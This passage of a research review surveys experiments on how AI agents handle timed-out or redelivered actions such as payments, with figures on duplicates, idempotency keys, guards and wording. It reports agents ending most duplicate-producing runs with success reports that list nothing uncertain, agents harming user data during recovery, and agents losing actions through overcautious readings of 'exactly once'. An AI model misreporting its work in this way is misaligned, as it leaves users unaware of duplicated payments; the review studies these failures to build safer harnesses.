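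The next experiment tested whether the planner's advice helps language models. gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash each worked through 29 cases twice, once with only the task and the evidence, and once with the planner's recommended next action as well. The software blocked unsafe proposals in both conditions, so the experiment measured progress and not safety.

The models reached certified completion in 30 of 58 runs with the advice and 9 of 58 without it. In 21 pairs, only the run with advice succeeded, and the reverse never happened. The software blocked 123 unsafe proposals in the runs with advice, down from 317 in the runs without it.

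Zhu and colleagues gave the planner information that a real agent would lack: every possible starting state, the delay of every request in flight, and the result of every later attempt in each possible future. The planner didn't know which future was real. The cases also came from task types that the researchers had used while developing the planner. Simple rules had matched the planner in the earlier test, so advice from those rules might have helped the models just as much, but the experiment didn't test this.

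### Expected cost or worst case

The two rules lead to different actions in the example with two independent empty read-backs. Under the cost rule, the agent should pay again because the probability that the bank has already paid is only 0.09. Under the stricter rule, it can't, because both searches might have missed a real payment. It still couldn't pay again after ten independent empty results, when that probability is below one in a million, so nearly every such invoice would stay unpaid to avoid a very rare duplicate.

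Under the stricter rule, Zhu and colleagues count a duplicate as a violation and a lost action as unfinished work, so doing nothing usually counts as safe. A rule that compared the worst outcome of repeating (D) with the worst outcome of stopping (L) would have the agent stop in this example, where D is 100 and L is 40, but pay again if a missed payment would be worse than a duplicate. If the invoice were for an insurance policy about to lapse, refusing to repeat the payment could be the more dangerous choice.

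The cost rule is reasonable when the company can tolerate either error and has records for estimating p. Examples are confirmation emails and small payments to a supplier that reliably returns overpayments. The stricter rule is more reasonable when a duplicate would do severe or permanent harm, or when the probabilities are little more than guesses. It is also attractive when a safe alternative takes little time or effort, such as a short wait with a known limit or a quick call to the bank.

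A strict rule protects the agent only against the possibilities the developer included. If the developer didn't allow for a request taking two hours to arrive, the agent may follow the rule exactly and still pay twice. With the cost rule, a developer who is unsure about such a delay can at least give it a small probability.

The cost rule is least reliable when many decisions share the same mistake. Suppose a bank outage leaves 200 payments in doubt, and the agent searches for each one twice while the list is frozen. If every search comes back empty, an agent that treats the two searches for each payment as independent expects about 17 duplicates when it pays again. If the backlog works as in the earlier example, the expected number is about 64, and the actual number could be far higher because one backlog can affect every payment. Limiting how many doubtful payments the agent may repeat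 before someone checks the results would contain the damage.

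## What experiments show language models do

When the payment of invoice 4471 times out, the model has to choose between checking, waiting, repeating and asking, usually without an estimate of how likely or how harmful each outcome is. In 2026, several research groups tested what models do in this situation. Most of their papers are preprints, and the agents worked with simulated services, so the percentages below may not apply to real banks.

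Li's test, called LIMBO, covers the widest range of failures. Nine models from five companies took part in 25,930 runs.

### Six services and a hidden ledger

LIMBO simulates social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and a system for deploying software. The agent gets an ordinary office task, such as charging two or three customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance department. Each task's instructions end with a request that every action happen exactly once. Besides using the services' tools, the agent can wait, which moves a simulated clock forward, or ask a simulated operator for help. At the end, it files a report with a status and a list of any operations it is unsure about.

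The services differ in how much they help an agent that is unsure whether it has acted. Billing accepts an idempotency key and lists every charge immediately. The sent mail folder can be two minutes out of date. One social media platform has no list of posts, so the agent cannot check whether it has posted.

In most runs, the test software makes one call go wrong in one of twelve ways:

- Four are timeouts. The request never runs, runs but loses its reply, runs 90 seconds later, or runs after a delay of between 40 seconds and two hours.
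- Two are general server errors, one before the action takes effect and one after.
- One is a timeout halfway through a batch.
- One is a redelivery, which looks to the agent like an ordinary success.
- Four are clear refusals, such as "too many requests".

A ledger hidden from the agent records every effect, including those the agent later undoes. A program compares this ledger with the job's requirements, so no language model has to judge the result. A run counts as an exactly-once success if every required effect exists at the end, none ever happened too many times, and the agent damaged no unrelated records.

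The experiment works only if the agent cannot tell whether a request that timed out took effect. To test this, Li compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the request had taken effect. The agent's first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of the pairs. When the same situation was run twice, the first actions matched in 82% of cases, so the hidden difference had no visible effect on what the agent did first.

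### What checking can settle

Li classifies six of the nine models as frontier models and two as weaker. The ninth, GPT-4.1, completed only part of the test, so it is not included in the averages.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Duplicates, frontier models | Duplicates, weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, and then the server reported an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
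| It took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| It arrived twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models do well in the first row because they usually check before repeating an action. If the bank has paid invoice 4471 and only the reply is missing, the agent checks the bank's list, finds the payment already there, and moves on to the email.

The same habit fails when the request is still being processed, because the agent checks before the result appears. In one of Li's examples, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn. Its request timed out, so it looked for the post, found none and published again. It checked the list of posts once more before finishing the rest of the job and reporting success. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the first request. GPT-6 Astra faced the same situation but asked the operator instead of publishing again, and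 the announcement appeared once.

All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a late request caused a duplicate, compared with 69% of those that repeated it within a minute. Nearly all of the 123 were using a service with a lagging list, and they waited as long as its documentation said the list might lag. But they counted from the error, and the lag begins only when the request takes effect. Of the 84 runs in which the agent never repeated the request, 99% ended with exactly one effect.

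When a request is redelivered, the agent receives an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to check. By then the action has already happened twice, and checking could reveal the duplicate but not prevent it. The rate of duplicates is almost the same for weak and strong models because it depends on whether the service can recognise the second copy of the request.

Li also estimated that when an immediate check could show whether the agent had already acted, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates and the service's rules for 30%. For late requests and redeliveries, the model accounted for 8% and the rules for 81%. A company that replaces a weak model with a strong one should therefore see fewer duplicates after lost replies, but not many fewer after redeliveries.

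A list of past actions can make an agent less careful. When an unprotected write had taken effect or was about to, frontier models duplicated it 28% of the time if they could look it up in a current list, 31% if the list lagged, and 13% if they could not look it up. The last rate was lower because in 87% of those runs the models asked the operator, who was simulated and always knew the truth.

The models' caution caused few lost actions. When the request had never executed, they completed the job in 99% of runs and created a duplicate in 0.6%.

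### Keys, retries and waiting

Li then changed the services and the harness to see what would reduce duplicates. Some of these tests, including the tests of waiting and of keys on every write, were not in the original research plan, so they are exploratory.

The most effective change was to let every write that was unsafe to repeat accept an idempotency key. Across four models, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. Duplicates after late requests fell from 61% to 9%, and those after redeliveries from 74% to 7%. Nobody told the agents to use the keys, but they attached one in 98% of the runs with a fault.

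The remaining duplicates came from agents that used keys inconsistently. In 432 cases, agents repeated a late request with its original key, and none caused a duplicate. In 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these ended in a duplicate. In two cases, the agent changed the key when it repeated the request, and both produced duplicates. When the harness attached the keys itself, exactly-once success rose to 99%.

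Automatic retries reduced the rate at which actions were completed exactly once from 72% to 50%. Many software libraries repeat a failed request without notifying the program that made it. If the bank pays invoice 4471 but the reply is lost, the library resends the request and the bank pays again before the model has any sign of a problem or can check whether the first payment went through.

Waiting worked well when the delay was short and known. In this test, the harness held back a repeated request until a set time after the original, checked for the original's effect, and let the repeat through only if it found no effect. The table shows exactly-once success for late requests and the average simulated time per run when delays varied.

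| Policy | Success, 90-second delay | Success, delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Time per run, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, attached by the harness | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

If the bank promised that every request would finish within 90 seconds, a five-minute wait would do slightly better than keys. But when delays varied, an hour's wait was long enough for only 82% of them, and repeating a request that took longer caused a duplicate. The percentages depend on the delays Li chose.

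Li also tested a *guard*, a layer of software between the model and the tools. It attaches keys where the service accepts them, checks before it lets a repeated write through, blocks repeats it cannot check, and reports unknown outcomes to the model. With the original services, most of which didn't accept keys, the guard raised exactly-once success for the weakest of the four models from 59% to 76%.

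For late requests, the guard raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate from 50% to 71%. The model was told that the guard would check before any identical retry, and it seems to have relied on this, asking the operator in 3% of runs instead of 12%. Duplicates rose because the guard could not detect requests in flight either. Li suggests that a harness should either attach keys silently or tell the model that the outcome is uncertain, without implying that the harness can resolve the uncertainty.

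No improvement to the agent or harness could have completely solved the problem. Li built a version of the guard that had a record of every request in flight, which no real harness has. It reached only 87% with the original services, mainly because it could not stop the network from delivering a request twice.

Three commercial harnesses, GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI, had duplicate rates of 26% to 30%, compared with 27% for a minimal harness. This similarity may not hold in longer work, because the jobs were short to medium in length and every run started with a fresh session. Li also notes that harnesses with other ways of retrying or summarizing might behave differently.

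### Other tests of lost replies

Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) introduced the matched pairs that LIMBO uses, in which the agent sees the same timeout whether or not its action took effect. As Li describes it, Sun tested five models on 81 software engineering templates. When the models had neither a stable key nor a way to query the action's status, they blindly repeated the action about half the time. This rate is not directly comparable with the 0.5% for frontier models in LIMBO, because a blind retry creates a duplicate only if the original action took effect, and the studies also used different models, tools and instructions.

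*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tests a wrapper that checks for the intended result after an unclear reply and repeats the call only if the result is missing. The agent had to either activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, or record an invoice. One model, Gemini Flash-Lite, did both tasks at three fault rates, with 25 runs for each combination.

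At the highest level, the wrapper reduced duplicates from 72% to 20% of runs in the customer job and from 76% to 20% in the invoice job. Four of the six reductions across all levels were statistically significant (p < 0.05). However, Mansoor and colleagues instructed the agent that lacked the wrapper to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of checking over a deliberately careless policy, and gives little evidence of what the model would have done by default.

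Li reproduced this wrapper in LIMBO, where agents could check for themselves. The wrapper raised exactly-once success for the weakest of four models from 59% to 62% and did not help the other three. A wrapper adds little if the model already checks, and it cannot detect a late request any better than the model can.

In a separate comparison, Mansoor and colleagues found that a wrapper that checked but never retried produced duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the one that retried when its check found nothing. The wrapper that never retried also completed slightly more jobs. They regard the two as comparable, but each retry does add another chance of error.

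In such tests, an agent that fails after a lost reply may have been unable to do the job in the first place. To account for this, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, ran every job twice, once normally and once with a fault, and measured recovery in the jobs the agent completed normally. In the main study, two small open models completed 84% of jobs when there was no fault. When a reply was lost, they recovered in 47% of the jobs they had completed normally.

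Idempotency keys helped only where the service recognised them. Just three of the twelve jobs used such services, so keys reduced duplicates from 53% of runs to 45%. Sah and colleagues later made all twelve services recognise keys and tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Duplicates disappeared, and the agents recovered in 741 of 762 runs.

The other 21 runs still failed. In 17, the model returned an empty or invalid response before it called any tool. In the remaining four, the service correctly ignored the repeated request, but the model then produced an invalid response and never finished the job. An invoice agent that failed this way could pay invoice 4471 exactly once but never email the supplier.

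Keys also did not help when a fault interrupted an action that had several parts. In four such jobs, agents that simply retried never recovered, with or without keys. Checking before retrying raised recovery to 26%, but all the recoveries were in one job, where the agent could see how much of the work was done. In another job, Git, a program for tracking versions of files, could not continue because the interrupted attempt had left a lock file behind, so the agent needed a way to repair the damage as well as evidence of what had happened.

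### How much depends on wording

The prompts in LIMBO included a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed it for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in cases where a check could show whether the action had already happened, and from 58% to 71% for late requests. They hardly changed for redeliveries. In the cases that a check could settle, duplicates rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for frontier models. A real user who just writes "pay invoice 4471" may therefore get more duplicates than the main results suggest.

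Duplicates rose from 22% to 34% when the tools' documentation no longer said how current the services' lists were. Adding a warning that a write was unsafe to repeat did not reduce duplicates.

An instruction to act exactly once can also make an agent too cautious. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, Retinraj (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on jobs such as sending one invoice. When the first request timed out without taking effect, the agent should have found this out and tried again. With the original wording, it did so correctly in only 39 of 576 runs. In every failed run, nothing was sent, so the action was lost.

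Retinraj then added two sentences. One explained that "exactly one" referred to the final effect, not the number of attempts. The other gave a procedure: check the status, retry with the same key if the action is absent, and stop if it has taken effect. All 576 runs then succeeded. In a later test, 276 of 288 runs succeeded with the explanation alone, and all 288 succeeded with the procedure alone.

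This suggests that the models read "exactly one" as permission for a single attempt. Retinraj wrote the clarification after seeing the failures, so the size of the improvement is specific to those instructions. But the same mistake is easy to make with invoice 4471, because "pay exactly once" could mean that one payment must reach the supplier or that the agent may send only one request. The user wants the first, and a developer can state that in the instructions.

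*RetryBench*, which Liu and colleagues built to test single decisions, shows how a small detail can distract a model that has been told the rules. It counts a retry as justified only if either the original attempt has ended without an effect and cannot take effect later, or the service guarantees that repeating the request with the chosen key will not create another effect. The test simulates each decision in every hidden state that fits the evidence, so a retry that avoids a duplicate only by luck doesn't count as justified.

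In one experiment, the agent had a valid key for its original request, and the prompt explained that reusing the key was safe. Some prompts also showed a second key that offered no protection. Liu and colleagues changed only the description of this decoy. GPT-5.6 Luna made 40 decisions with each version.

| Description of the decoy key | Retried with the valid key | Retried with the decoy | Left the matter unresolved |
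|---|---|---|---|
| No decoy shown | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

The word "recovery" apparently made the decoy look like the right key for the situation. The "unrelated" label caused no duplicates, but it kept the model from finishing the job in 18 cases where it could have done so safely. A test that counted only duplicates would rate that label as highly as "alternative". Rewording the descriptions gave similar results. The model retried correctly in 27 of 120 cases with recovery labels and 113 of 120 with neutral ones.

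Two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, used the valid key every time. All the models ran with reasoning turned off and a short output limit, so Luna might do better with reasoning turned on and a longer limit. The finding is still a reason to keep old keys out of the context or to have the harness choose the key.

### Failures that nobody planted

All of these experiments inject faults, so they cannot show how often agents cause harm when faults occur naturally. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, looked for natural failures in recorded runs of AppWorld, the simulated-app test used in the compaction studies.

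AppWorld agents write short programs that can each make several calls. Suppose an invoice agent writes a program that pays invoice 4471 and then emails the supplier, but the email line contains an error. The payment goes through, the program stops at the email, and the agent sees an error message. It corrects the line and runs the whole program again, which makes a second payment. This happens because the agent didn't notice that the first payment had worked, not because a reply was lost or the agent forgot anything.

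In 13,988 runs, Trofimov and Novikov found 1,897 programs that made at least one write before failing. In 71% of these cases, the agent issued the same writes again. Many such repeats do no harm, so the researchers compared the apps' databases before the failure, after it and at the end of the run in a sample of 200 failures.

The researchers could confirm 145 cases in which part of the program had taken effect. They could judge the outcome in 143, and the agent's recovery did harm in 30 of those. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate a harm rate of about 25%, with a margin from 16% to 34%. Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 duplicated an effect, four deleted the user's data, and six did something new and wrong, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for.

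The estimate is rough. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved a shopping app, one small model accounted for more than half of them, and only nine of the 200 sampled failures came from models released in 2026. Language models assigned the first labels, although an author reviewed every case marked as harmful. The agents may also have made some of the wrong purchases without any failure beforehand.

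The recordings provide a realistic test of keys calculated from a request's arguments. Such keys would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on which arguments the keys included. But they would also have matched necessary writes in 30 runs, for example when an agent emptied the shopping cart and then had to add the same product again. Blocking those writes would have caused lost actions.

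### Success reports after a duplicate

Users may not learn about a duplicate from the agent. In LIMBO's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate, and 90% of them ended with the agent reporting that the job was complete. In 80%, the agent also listed no operation as uncertain. Someone who reads that invoice 4471 has been paid and the supplier has been informed has no reason to look for a second payment.

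Some of these reports are more careless than others. Li's duplicate rates imply that about 85% of the duplicates came from late requests and redeliveries. After a redelivery, the agent has seen only a success message, so "completed" is an honest report of what it knows. After a late request, it has seen a timeout and could have mentioned that the original request might still go through. Better reporting would help with late requests, but only a later check of the bank's records would reveal a duplicate caused by redelivery.

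Tests that check only whether the job got done can miss duplicates. In Mansoor and colleagues' invoice job, the agent without the wrapper succeeded in 96% of runs at the highest fault level, but 76% of runs contained a duplicate write. According to Trofimov and Novikov, *When to Cross the Rubicon* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) found that the scoring program of τ²-bench, a test for customer service agents, accepts a duplicated refund.

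Agents rarely repair the damage later. Trofimov and Novikov found 51 runs in their sample with a harmful action during recovery, including some in which they could not confirm the partial failure. In 49 of the 51, the harm remained at the end of the run.

### What happens when the agent forgets

In all the tests of lost replies above, the agent's context still contains its own request, so they test how agents handle unknown results more than how they handle forgetting. The 0.5% duplicate rate for lost replies therefore doesn't apply to an agent that lost its record of a payment when its context was compacted. Frontier models avoid duplicates after a lost reply because the timeout prompts them to check, but an agent with no record of the payment has no timeout in its context to prompt a check.

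No published experiment appears to have measured how often a model in ordinary use repeats a completed action, such as a payment, after its context is compacted or wiped. The compaction studies count repeated work and failed tasks, while Xu's crash tests replayed model responses from before the crash. Sah and colleagues classify a crash between the acknowledgement and the next save as a separate kind of failure, but their harness could not reproduce it faithfully.

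The Rubicon study interrupts agents with crashes around a tool call. Trofimov and Novikov report that the agents generated new idempotency keys in 29 of 66 recoveries, which would remove the original keys' protection against duplicates. Another 2026 study, *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stops AppWorld agents after a write and varies both the receipt they see and whether the write's effect exists. Agents shown a success receipt completed more tasks when the effect existed and fewer when it didn't. The study did not measure duplicate actions.

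In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) restored agents to earlier checkpoints, which removes the record of anything the agents had done since those checkpoints, much as context compaction might. They found inconsistencies in all five systems they tested and produced a double payment with LangGraph. They were studying security and constructed the payment case themselves, so it shows that such a duplicate can happen but not how often it does.

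Evidence is scarce partly because few systems deal with the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running over long periods, describes duplicate side effects after a restart as an especially serious failure. Of the 435 works it covers, only 27 describe any way to roll back.

LIMBO's matched-pair method would suit the missing experiment. In one version, an agent would pay invoice 4471, receive the acknowledgement and continue with other work until the harness compacts its context into a summary that omits the payment. The other version would be identical except that the summary includes the payment. The difference in duplicate payments would measure the effect of forgetting. Repeating both versions with a false statement in the summary that the supplier was emailed would similarly test for lost emails.
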